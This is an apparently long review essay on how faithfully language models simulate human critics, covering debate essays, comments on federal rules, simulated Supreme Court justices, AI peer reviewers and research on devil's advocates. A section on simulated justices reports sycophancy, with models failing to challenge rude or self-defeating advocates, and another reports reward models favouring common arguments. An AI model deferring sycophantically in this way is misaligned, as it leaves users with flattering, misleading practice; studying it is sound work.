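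The way a user asks for variety also matters. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven models answer 100 questions on which reasonable people disagree. Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference to the range of opinions, and raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random, also had little effect. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but Yao's models wrote each answer without seeing the others, while a model in Kim and colleagues' variety condition wrote all its essays in one response and could avoid repeating itself. Someone who wants ten different objections will therefore probably get more variety by asking for all ten at once than by making ten separate requests.

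Yao found that a one-sentence role, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", widened the range of opinions 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple methods. Adding age, race, gender and location to the role didn't consistently help, and with some models it narrowed the range. Separate answers, repeated follow-up questions and group discussions among personas produced largely different sets of opinions, so combining them covered more opinions than refining any one. But these results only concern variety, and Gemini's essays show that a model's writing can become much more varied without covering many more human arguments.

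### Writing as a particular person

A user preparing for a known opponent can tell the model what that person thinks. To see whether this brings out the person's actual reasons, Kim and colleagues looked at 16 debates in which at least three human writers and all five models had made the same main argument. Among the human writers, 41.0% of the supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' plain essays and 22.9% in their varied ones.

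When all five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their supporting points were unique. When one model wrote as several different people, the rate averaged 18.4%, less than half the rate among the people themselves. Essays written from a real person's position matched 44% to 47% of the real writers' supporting points, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 44% for the plain essays.

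That is a small improvement for a prompt that reveals the person's conclusion. But in these debates, the models reached the same conclusion without being told it, so the description mostly added a background and a tone. A description might help more where the model would otherwise have argued for a different conclusion.

Human writers also more often used a specific case or concrete measure as a supporting point, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes separated from cars by a physical barrier. The models more often used general statements, such as that cybersecurity failures create "significant externalities". Such points fit many disputes, and sometimes both sides of the same dispute. In 26 debates, essays by models on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting points, about twice the human rate of 6.5%. On whether sport should allow doping, models writing for and against both objected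 that rich athletes and nations get better drugs. A simulated opponent may therefore accept more of the user's premises than a real one would.

### Whether the missing arguments are missing objections

Editors who commission a debate want contributors who disagree, and a writer who compares hygiene to religious ritual is more interesting to read than a third writer on hand washing. The human unique rate is therefore probably higher than it would be among people at a meeting. Models asked for variety are a fairer comparison than models that weren't, and some of them have a higher unique rate than the human writers while others have a lower one.

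Coverage of about half is also hard to judge without a human baseline. The unique rate gives a rough one, since 65.3% of human arguments had no match among up to four fellow contributors and about 35% therefore did. A single model asked for variety matched at least half of the distinct human arguments. On this comparison, the model's arguments were a better guide to what a contributor would say than the other contributors' arguments were, although the editors' choices lower the human figure.

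*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) made a proper human comparison, but for creative tasks: thinking of new uses for an object, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The study split people's responses at random into two equal samples and measured how much of the first sample the second covered, then replaced the second sample with a model's responses. A response counted as covered if one in the other sample was close to it in meaning. The second human sample covered about 89% of the first, while five small open models averaged 50% to 55% at the more random of two settings. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. This suggests that a fresh group of ordinary people would cover more of the first group's responses than a model would, but the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and results from creative tasks may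 not apply to objections to a plan.

Another problem is that the models may have read the Times debates in training, since the feature ended in 2018. That would make their coverage look better than it would be on a new dispute. The gap in uniqueness doesn't depend on this exposure, because it also appears in six Boston Review forums from May 2025 onwards, most of them too recent for at least one model to have seen. In those forums, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' plain ones.

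### Objections to proposed regulations

American federal agencies usually have to publish draft rules, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. No editor chooses the commenters, and many of them have something to lose, so they resemble the residents at the town meeting more than essayists do. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments and used 558 proposed rules to test five models, the newest being GPT-5. Each model read a rule's provisions and listed claims about them. Another model then matched these claims with 43,371 claims from real comments.

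With a plain prompt, 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched something a commenter had said, and the models covered 27% to 40% of the commenters' claims. The researchers also tried several aids.

| Prompt | GPT-5: precision | GPT-5: coverage | GPT-5-mini: precision | GPT-5-mini: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.1% | 37.8% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Seven personas, pooled | 20.3% | 60.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
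| Two human comments as examples | 20.3% | 29.0% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| Facts from comments on other rules | 24.7% | 28.6% | 21.2% | 31.7% |

The personas, such as an industry representative or a labor union, raised coverage mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims with them. Spangher and colleagues therefore give personas little credit. But precision didn't fall, and a lawyer wants a longer list if the share of real objections stays the same. The coverage figures may also be too low, because the researchers compared each model claim with only the three most similar human claims, so a broad claim that matched twenty comments could count for three at most.

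The researchers conclude that the models lack information more than instructions, since supplying facts raised GPT-5's precision more than supplying personas did. But the same facts reduced its coverage by nine points. The facts also came from comments on other rules, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user supplies the facts of the dispute at hand, such as the town's earlier promise to reopen a street.

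GPT-5-mini also objected differently from the public. Only 5.1% of its claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of human claims, and 85.9% recommended changing it, compared with 43.8%. About 60% of its claims were procedural, compared with 16% of the public's. Arguments from values made up 4.5% of its claims and 26.6% of human ones, and it almost never cited personal experience. The task was to say how a rule should change, which invites amendments, but the models did something similar in the Times essays, where they followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people. A model playing a resident who opposes any closure is therefore likely to ask for a better-designed one instead.

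The mismatch was particularly large for labor unions. About three quarters of their claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. When Spangher and colleagues told a model to write as a union, its stance changed, but its arguments were still about procedure and cost. An employer who rehearsed with it would get little practice answering the safety arguments that unions mostly make.

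### Rare arguments and strong ones

Coverage measures how many people make an argument, not how good it is. The only writer to bring up suburban mess may not have persuaded most readers. Kim and colleagues accept that distinctive arguments aren't necessarily better, so a model that leaves them out may lose little of value.

Sometimes a lot would be lost without the arguments that human commenters make. When the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted airspace that could be active on any weekday, a commenter pointed out that the planned use came to fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited it to 36 days. When the government proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded, a commenter replied that passengers mainly needed to know if a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule required airlines to tell them before the cabin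 door closed whether it was on board. Both points are narrow and depend on knowing the details, and models missed this kind of argument most often in the Times debates.

Because *DOCKET* links comments to final rules, researchers could use it to check whether agencies adopt the claims that models miss. Adoption is an imperfect sign of an argument's strength, since agencies also respond to political pressure, but it is a better sign than the number of people who made the argument.

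The models' extra arguments also need checking. In a debate about salt shakers on restaurant tables, three of the five models argued for removing them so that people would eat less salt, while none of the six human writers did. Measured against those writers, the argument is a false alarm, but a restaurant owner would still be wise to have an answer to it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with a check on validity, meaning whether people support a view or regard it as defensible. That would keep the salt argument and remove claims that nobody supports or finds defensible.

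Models do most of the matching in these studies, which could also hide rare arguments, because a model may match an argument it has rarely encountered to a familiar one. The same paper advises checking automated judges against people, particularly on views unfamiliar to the judge. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), models sorted 1,260 public comments on a food-assistance rule, and models with similar scores on stance still grouped the comments into different themes. The hand check by Kim and colleagues is reassuring about main arguments in general, but 100 pairs are too few to show much about the rarest ones.

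### Evaluators that prefer the common argument

Kim and colleagues also gave the essays to six automated evaluators. Some were reward models, which are trained on people's preferences and used to score a model's answers during post-training. In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument somebody else had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments in most debates. Among human essays, they did so in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, though the 59% result could be chance.

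Common arguments may be common because they are better. An evaluator that scored essays on 15 aspects of argument quality preferred the shared arguments in 62% of debates and the unique ones in the other 38%, so rarity is a poor guide to quality.

Some evidence also suggests that people prefer familiar answers simply because they are familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which human annotators preferred the more typical of two equally correct answers. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would learn the bias too, and training a language model on its scores should make rare arguments rarer. In a simplified simulation, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on samples selected by a biased filter, and the smallest group in the data shrank and in some runs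 vanished. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared versions of one open model at different stages of post-training. The version trained only on example answers repeated itself less than the versions that had also learned from preferences or rewards. This evidence comes from toy data and fiction, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. The narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that further training on examples can bring a model's variety closer to a human target, whether it starts with too little or too much.

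The same preference can undo a user's efforts. Someone who collects forty objections from five models may then ask one of the models to pick the best ten or summarise the list. Asking it to pick risks the bias that Kim and colleagues measured. Summaries can also be biased. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on tariff policy, and every model represented the views of self-described minorities less well than other views.

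Real objections do even worse in such a ranking. When a person and a model made the same main argument, both general-purpose reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate. So a town that already has an angry letter from a shop owner should not let a model rank that letter against simulated ones, because the real letter would probably come last.

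## Simulated judges and reviewers compared with real ones

Courts and scientific publishing provide better evidence of a simulation's accuracy than town meetings or negotiations do. A town learns its residents' objections only at the meeting, and someone who rehearses a negotiation may never learn how accurate the simulated opponent was. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, publishes transcripts of its hearings, so researchers can compare a simulated justice's questions with the ones the real justices asked. Some journals and conferences also publish their reviewers' reports. Because several reviewers usually judge the same paper, these reports also show how much real reviewers agree.

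### Nine simulated justices

Before a hearing, lawyers who can afford it rehearse in a moot court, where colleagues or former judges play the judges. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could fill this role. They used 62 Supreme Court cases, divided into 168 sections. Each section begins with one advocate's opening statement, and the average length is 89 speaking turns. The paper gives inconsistent dates for the hearings, the first half of 2024 in one place and the 2024–25 session in another. The date matters because a model trained after a hearing may have read the transcript.

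Each simulator received the facts of the case, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and then wrote that justice's remark. Five of the eight simulators were models with a persona prompt: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The other three were agents, built on Gemini, GPT-4o and gpt-oss, that could search the case's filings and look up a justice's voting record before writing a remark.

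To measure coverage, the researchers picked 30 sections at random and had GPT-4o list the legal issues raised in each. Each simulator then responded to the opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, producing 27 questions per section. Five of the eight simulators asked about some part of more than 60% of the issues, but even the best simulator asked about every part of an issue for only 41% of them.

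The stricter measure can be harsh. In a tax case, one issue was whether decisions by the tax authority's Appeals Office are formal and binding, or informal and without future effect. A simulated justice asked why the office's decision about how much the taxpayer owed couldn't be appealed. The question counted as touching on the issue but not covering it, because it didn't ask how formal the decision was. An advocate who had prepared an answer to it would probably still have been ready for part of the real exchange.

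The 60% figure is also hard to interpret. The simulators were given only the opening statement, while the real justices raised issues over dozens of turns and could follow up on the advocate's answers, so a full simulated hearing might have covered more. On the other hand, 27 attempts is generous, and the researchers don't report precision, so an advocate can't tell how many of the 27 questions aren't worth preparing for. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to decide which issues the questions covered, and the simulator that came first on the looser measure was the same model with a persona prompt. The most useful comparison would be with a bench of human lawyers in a moot court, but the study didn't include one.

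Coverage varied a lot between hearings. Even the best simulator touched on only about half of the issues in some sections, but it covered about 90% in others.

The simulated justices also asked fewer kinds of questions than the real ones. The researchers sorted the remarks by purpose and found that the simulated justices mostly criticised the advocate's position or asked what a ruling would imply for other cases. The real justices' remarks were spread more evenly over the categories, which also include requests for background, help for an advocate the justice agrees with, jokes, and points meant for the other justices. The researchers also sorted the remarks by legal subject, and found that the simulated justices mostly asked how to interpret a statute.

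Friendly questions matter more to a lawyer's preparation than jokes do, because an advocate who has practised only against hostile questions may mistake a justice's offer of help for an attack. The simulated questions were more adversarial overall than the real ones, and more so when the prompt told the model to humble the advocate with very difficult questions. Adding a description of the justice's judicial philosophy did not noticeably change the tone.

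### Advocates who misbehave or give up their case

A simulated judge can ask tough questions and still fail to object when an advocate behaves badly or undermines their own case. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies that a real justice should challenge and inserted them into real exchanges as the advocate's latest words. Fifty replies breached courtroom decorum, 50 baited the justice with political views that the justice is known to reject, and 50 conceded much of the advocate's own case. Another model then decided whether the simulated justice challenged each reply.

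The best simulators challenged fewer than 40% of the breaches of decorum, and all of them challenged fewer than 10% of the provocations and fewer than 10% of the concessions. When one advocate suggested that everyone start wearing fedoras and smoking cigars in court again, Llama's simulated justice objected to the flippancy, while GPT-4o's went straight on to the wording of the procedural rule.

The researchers attribute these results to sycophancy. That explanation is plausible for the decorum result, but the other two figures probably exaggerate the problem. In one reply they print as an example of sycophancy, Gemini's justice was responding to a government lawyer who had started arguing for the other side. The justice restated the government's position as the lawyer had argued it "until a moment ago" and asked, "Is that still your position?" This looks like a polite way to confirm a concession,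 and a real justice might well say the same.

A real justice might also ignore political bait. The researchers invented the provocations, so they had no real reactions to compare with. They mention scoring the replies to all the altered statements for all three kinds of challenge. It is unclear whether they calculated the percentages over that whole set. If they did, many of the statements gave the justice no reason to make the kind of challenge being measured.

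The simulators were much better at spotting bad reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-4o write replies that each contained one of ten flaws, such as presenting two options as if there were no others, and checked the 176 examples by hand. The best simulators caught more than 80% of the cases for seven of the ten flaws. They had the most trouble with misused numbers and with conclusions drawn from unrepresentative samples. These results suggest that the simulated justices were generally willing to challenge an argument, even though they often carried on as normal when the advocate was rude or abandoned the argument altogether.

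### Why a realistic question is poor evidence of fidelity

The researchers also asked law students and graduate researchers in AI and law to choose the more realistic of two possible next remarks. Remarks from each source appeared in 152 comparisons, with a win counting as one point and a tie as half. The table shows the results alongside each simulator's rank for touching on the real issues.

| Source of the remarks | Win rate for realism | Rank for coverage |
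|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 55.6% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.6% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.3% | 2 |
| Real justices | 41.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, agent | 40.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.5% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.9% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 21.4% | 6 |

Four of the simulators had higher win rates than the real justices. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models were prompted to probe the advocate's argument, so every simulated remark was a substantial question, while a real justice's remark may only settle a point of procedure.

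Across the eight simulators, the rankings for realism and for coverage of the real issues have a correlation of about −0.2. GPT-4o came third for realism and last for coverage, while gpt-oss-120b came first for coverage and second to last for realism. Eight simulators are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a user could not have judged their coverage from how realistic they sounded.

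This makes sense because the annotators didn't know what the justice had been about to ask, so they could only compare each remark with their idea of what justices usually ask. A typical question can therefore be rated above an unusual real one. Judging one remark at a time also hides repetition. If a simulated justice asks about statutory interpretation nine times out of ten, each of those questions still sounds like one a justice would ask. And an ordinary exchange doesn't show how the simulator would react if the advocate conceded the case.

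Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, had DeepSeek-V3 play every role in a criminal trial. Three legally qualified experts compared records of 20 real trials with simulations of the same cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the simulated judge's overall performance in 95% of the trials, and the simulated prosecutor's and defence lawyer's in all of them.

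Yet the simulated court sometimes got basic procedure wrong. In one case, the real judge had the bailiff show the defendant his statement of guilt to verify, while the simulated judge only asked whether he had signed it voluntarily. The simulated prosecutor in the same case asked leading questions. In a separate test on 200 cases, the simulated prison sentences differed from the real ones by 35% on average. The experts may have been right about which performance was better, but a better performance can still be a poor prediction of what a real court will do. Lawyers' preferences were similarly unreliable for simulated witnesses, whose testimony two of three lawyers found at least as plausible as real testimony.

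The models in the Supreme Court study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The researchers also acknowledge that none of the people involved had argued before an appeals court, and that experienced advocates might care about different questions. Their simulation leaves out the justices' interruptions and exchanges with one another, and they didn't test whether practising with it makes people better advocates.

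### How far real reviewers agree

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's peer reviews with human ones, a kind of comparison the court study lacks. The researchers had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They measured how many of GPT-4's comments an individual human reviewer had also made, and how many of one human reviewer's comments another had also made.

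| Average overlap | Nature journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one human reviewer | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| Two human reviewers | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4's comments on a different paper and one human reviewer | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The last row shows that GPT-4 tailored at least some of its remarks to the paper it was reviewing. The second row is a useful baseline because a simulated reviewer shouldn't be called unfaithful for disagreeing with real reviewers as much as they disagree with each other.

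GPT-4 slightly exceeded the human figure, however, which a model can do by making only obvious comments. Suppose each reviewer of a paper makes two obvious comments that everyone makes and two that no one else does. Any two reviewers then share half of their comments. A model that made only the two obvious comments would share all of its comments with every reviewer, but would miss the points unique to each. GPT-4 leaned toward widely shared points. At the Nature journals, it found 11% of the points that a single reviewer had raised and 32% of those that three or more had raised. Models were also more likely to find shared arguments in the New York Times debates.

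Reviewers also disagree about how good a paper is. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human reviewers scored 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 scored 0.36 and 0.26, and three of the other four models scored clearly below the human level. Because human reviewers agree so little with each other, an author can't expect a simulated reviewer to predict a particular reviewer's verdict.

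*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that used manuscripts as the reviewers first saw them, before revision. It covered 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from Nature Communications. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers of an ICLR paper together found, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of those found by the others. At Nature Communications, the figures were 33% and 14%.

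GPT-5 achieved this mostly by writing more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for people, and contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11. When the researchers compared equal numbers of weaknesses, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer. An author preparing for review can read all 36 concerns, so the full review's coverage is the relevant measure, but the author still has to guess which concerns the real reviewers will raise. GPT-5 was more useful for serious problems, covering 46% of the concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

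*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites a report that flagged about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Some of the agreement between models and reviewers at that conference may therefore be agreement with AI-generated reviews.

### What simulated reviewers stress and neglect

The biggest difference in the early comparison was over novelty. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about 11 times less likely than people to comment on whether a paper's idea was new, and about seven times more likely to comment on the implications of the research. *Beyond Imitation*, an October 2026 benchmark whose models include GPT-5.1, reports that human reviewers still criticise novelty more heavily than models do. One possible reason is that a reviewer has to know the recent literature to judge novelty, and researchers often switch off web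 search in these tests so that the models can't look up the real reviews.

Models also criticise unclear writing less than people do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the human reviewers of 898 papers and found that clarity made up a smaller share of nearly every model's criticisms. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15 for GPT-5.4. Several models criticised reproducibility more often than people did, by up to 13 points. Models may criticise clarity less because they can read a badly organised paper without the effort that annoys a human reader, though the researchers didn't test this. Most models matched the human pattern more closely in their praise than in their criticism.

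*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The models' reviews more often included the criticism that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough existing ones, while the human reviews more often included questions about how much computing the method needs. Unlike a model, a reviewer with a limited budget has an obvious reason to ask about that.

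Models also ask for more work than human reviewers do. Fichtl and colleagues found that people attached a recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they raised, while GPT-5 attached one to every weakness. People more often asked for a clarification or a change to the text, and models more often asked for another experiment or analysis. Similarly, models simulating public comments on regulations tended to propose amendments where real commenters simply objected. Human reviewers sometimes think a paper isn't interesting enough, and more experiments can't resolve that objection.

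Many models score papers too high. GPT-5 gave the 50 ICLR papers an average of 6.8 out of 10, while people gave them 4.3. Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave about 7.9 to accepted and rejected papers alike. But GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR 2025 papers that Li and colleagues used about half a point lower than people did, so an author who wants a realistic verdict has to check how the particular model's scores compare with people's.

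Newer models can roughly predict which papers a conference will accept. All three that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested rated accepted papers above rejected ones. None distinguished papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, whereas the human ratings did. That comparison favours people, because the conference bases its decisions partly on the human ratings. The human score was also an average over several reviewers, which is steadier than a single model's rating.

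### Asking for an expert reviewer

A user who notices these gaps might tell the model to review like an expert. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) tried this in *Beyond Human-Likeness* with Gemma 3, an open 27-billion-parameter model, on 600 ICLR 2025 submissions. Their expert prompt emphasised the importance of the problem, the theoretical contribution, and whether the evidence supports the claims.

They sorted the weaknesses in each review by level. High-order weaknesses concern a paper's concepts, contribution, significance or acknowledgement of its limits. Lower-order ones concern facts and procedures. They also scored how fully a reviewer argued each weakness, from 1 for a bare assertion to 5 for a criticism that addresses counterarguments. Finally, they counted the questions that suggested a specific improvement.

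| Measure | People | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt closed less than half of the gap in high-order weaknesses. It mainly made Gemma argue every point at greater length, although Gemma already did this more than people. Gemma's questions also became less useful for revising the paper. The longer arguments might lead an author to overestimate how much more expert the reviewer had become.

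The measure of argument depth is rough because Gemma also classified the criticisms. Its labels for whether a criticism gave reasons matched a human check only 65% of the time. Gemma is also much weaker than the leading models, which may respond better to such a prompt. Still, Carro and colleagues' debaters also wrote more elaborate arguments for the side they didn't believe and lost with them, so elaboration is weak evidence that a criticism would trouble anyone.

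### The newest models and the appendix

Machine-learning papers have a main body with a page limit, followed by an appendix that can run to dozens of pages. Ghosh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) to review recent conference papers, and traced each criticism to the part of the paper it concerned. On the ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the models' criticisms drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of human reviewers' criticisms in the 2021 to 2024 rounds. The share was less than 30% for GPT-5, so it has risen as models have improved.

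Only 14% of the models' appendix criticisms relied on the appendix alone, and most of the rest compared it with the main text. For example, one review identified a term whose weight in an equation differed from the weight given in two appendices. The models' reviews also contained repeated requests for more runs, significance tests and confidence intervals. People who criticised an appendix often complained that the authors had hidden something essential there. About a third of their appendix criticisms concerned presentation, compared with 2% of the models'.

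The models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain what the problem is and why it matters, although human reviewers often disputed those explanations. An author who rehearses with one of these models will therefore get plenty of practice defending the details of the experiments but very little defending the reason for doing them.

The size of the difference is uncertain, partly because a model did the tracing. The human and model reviews also covered different papers from different years, and the researchers chose papers with appendices of at least 10 pages for the human reviews but at least 15 for the model reviews. These differences could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

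### Misses in both settings and possible improvements

Simulated judges and reviewers both tend to accept the other side's framing of its case. The reviewers examine the experiments without asking whether the question was worth studying, and the justices often keep questioning an argument that the advocate has just dropped. Both also react less than people do to how someone presents a case, letting an advocate's rudeness or a paper's bad writing pass. Both keep asking the same few kinds of question, the justices about the meaning of a statute and the reviewers about further experiments.

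A user can work around some of this by asking separately for each kind of objection that models neglect. An author could ask why the problem doesn't matter, which earlier paper did the same thing, and where a tired reader would get lost. The test with Gemma suggests that naming such concerns in a general prompt won't be enough, but none of these studies tested asking for them one at a time.

Some of the differences may be improvements on the human critic. An error in a table on page 30 is worth finding, even though few human reviewers would have found it. The simulated justices' ability to catch faulty logic is useful to a lawyer even if the real justices would have missed the fault. In one case that *PRISM* (2026) describes, four human reviewers found 14 valid flaws in a paper, half of them in the design of the experiments. An AI reviewer also found 14, including five about where the method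 applies, and almost none of them matched the flaws the humans found.

The extra objections may not be new or correct, however. Li and colleagues cite research in which models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that authors had already admitted. Ghosh and colleagues say many of the appendix criticisms are valid, but they didn't check them for correctness. Someone still has to decide which points would change the paper's conclusions.

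Authors may have to prepare for these objections anyway, because real reviewers have started making them. Criticisms of the appendix made up 6% of the total in ICLR reviews written in 2024, 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, when reviewers could use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ghosh and colleagues note that the timing doesn't prove the cause, but the most likely explanation is that reviewers are copying from models. If so, simulated reviewers are becoming more faithful partly because real reviewers use the same models.

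## Whether an opponent must believe what it argues

An author has to answer a criticism in a review even if the reviewer copied it from a model and doesn't believe it. In conversation, though, people often care whether the person arguing with them believes what they say. If they are right to care, a simulated opponent has a fault that better arguments can't fix, because its user knows it is only following a prompt.

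### Mill's reasons for wanting believers

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for sincere opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that in morals, politics and religion, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. People who know only their own side therefore can't say why they are right, even when they are. Mill thought they must hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", who argue in earnest and do their utmost, and not just from their own teachers, who supply refutations along with the arguments.

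Mill combines several reasons here. Believers may know the best arguments for their view, they may press them harder than anyone else would, and listeners may take them more seriously. A well-read and determined unbeliever could in principle match a believer's knowledge and effort. But how seriously an argument is taken depends on the audience, which can respond differently to the same speech from two different people.

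Mill also asks how anyone can know that an answer to an objection is satisfactory if the objectors have no chance to say that it isn't. On this view, believers are needed to judge the reply as well as to make the objection.

Yet Mill also accepted substitutes for sincere opponents. In the same passage, he praises the example of Cicero, who studied an adversary's case at least as hard as his own and didn't have to believe it. And where an important truth has no opponents, Mill says that people must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. The town that wants to close its high street, by contrast, has real opponents but wants to hear from them before the meeting.

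### Real and assigned dissent between people

From 1587, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, argue against each candidate for sainthood. The term now covers anyone assigned to argue against a group's view, whatever they believe. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) two experiments comparing devil's advocates with authentic dissenters.

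In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone initially favored less than $150,000. The messages each person received were all prepared in advance. In them, two of the other members agreed with that person. The third also agreed, argued for a large award as a personal opinion, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for the large award were the same whether they were presented as a personal opinion or as a devil's advocate's.

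Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of their original position. Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right. However, Nemeth's account compares them with people who faced an authentic dissenter, so it doesn't establish that a devil's advocate leaves a group more attached to its first view than no dissent would.

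For the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate could close the gap. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed objections from a script. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

- one whose own opinion nobody knew;
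- one whom the others knew to disagree with the assigned position;
- one whom the others knew to agree with it.

Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ measurably in their effect. The result for the last kind is the most surprising, because she differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked to speak. She used the same words, believed what she was saying, and everyone knew that she believed it.

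Nemeth's explanation is that a person assigned to dissent doesn't show the courage of someone who dissents unasked, and that listeners don't bother trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth similarly says that one can't really argue with a person who is pretending.

Because both experiments used scripts, the authentic dissenters had no better arguments than the devil's advocates and couldn't press them any harder. The difference must have come from the audience, so these results support only the part of Mill's argument about a serious hearing. They also show that an audience can respond this way without a real believer, as long as it thinks the dissenter is sincere. The "authentic" dissenter was a set of prepared messages in one experiment and an accomplice with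 a script in the other.

#### Evidence in favour of devil's advocates

No failed replication of these experiments seems to have been published, but other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, since an assigned critic could be worse than a sincere one and still be better than no critic at all.

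Studies mostly find that real disagreement helps. De Dreu and Weingart report that Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) found that teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion than when they had agreed. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, found the same in groups that had received no training. Training groups to recognise their biases made them discuss more information, but it didn't improve their decisions. Klocke also describes a 2006 experiment in which disagreement helped even when nobody initially favoured the right answer, mainly because groups that disagreed brought up and repeated more information.

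The dissenters in these studies wrote their own arguments, which is closer to real life than following a script. But this makes it harder to tell whether their advantage came from what they knew, how hard they argued, or how seriously the others took them.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) combined the two kinds of dissent. Three-person groups divided money between two options over several decisions, which showed how far they escalated, meaning kept investing in a losing course of action. Some groups agreed at the outset and others didn't, and some groups of each kind appointed a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps appointing one makes it easier for people with real doubts to speak up. If so, a devil's advocate may be most useful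 in a group that is less united than it looks, and Nemeth's participants, who all saw a majority on their own side, were a hard test of the technique.

### Models as devil's advocates in groups

Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin introduced a devil's advocate run by a language model in 2024. It challenged the conclusions of teams making risk predictions and could improve their decisions under the right conditions, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026). Three later experiments with newer systems show more fully how people react.

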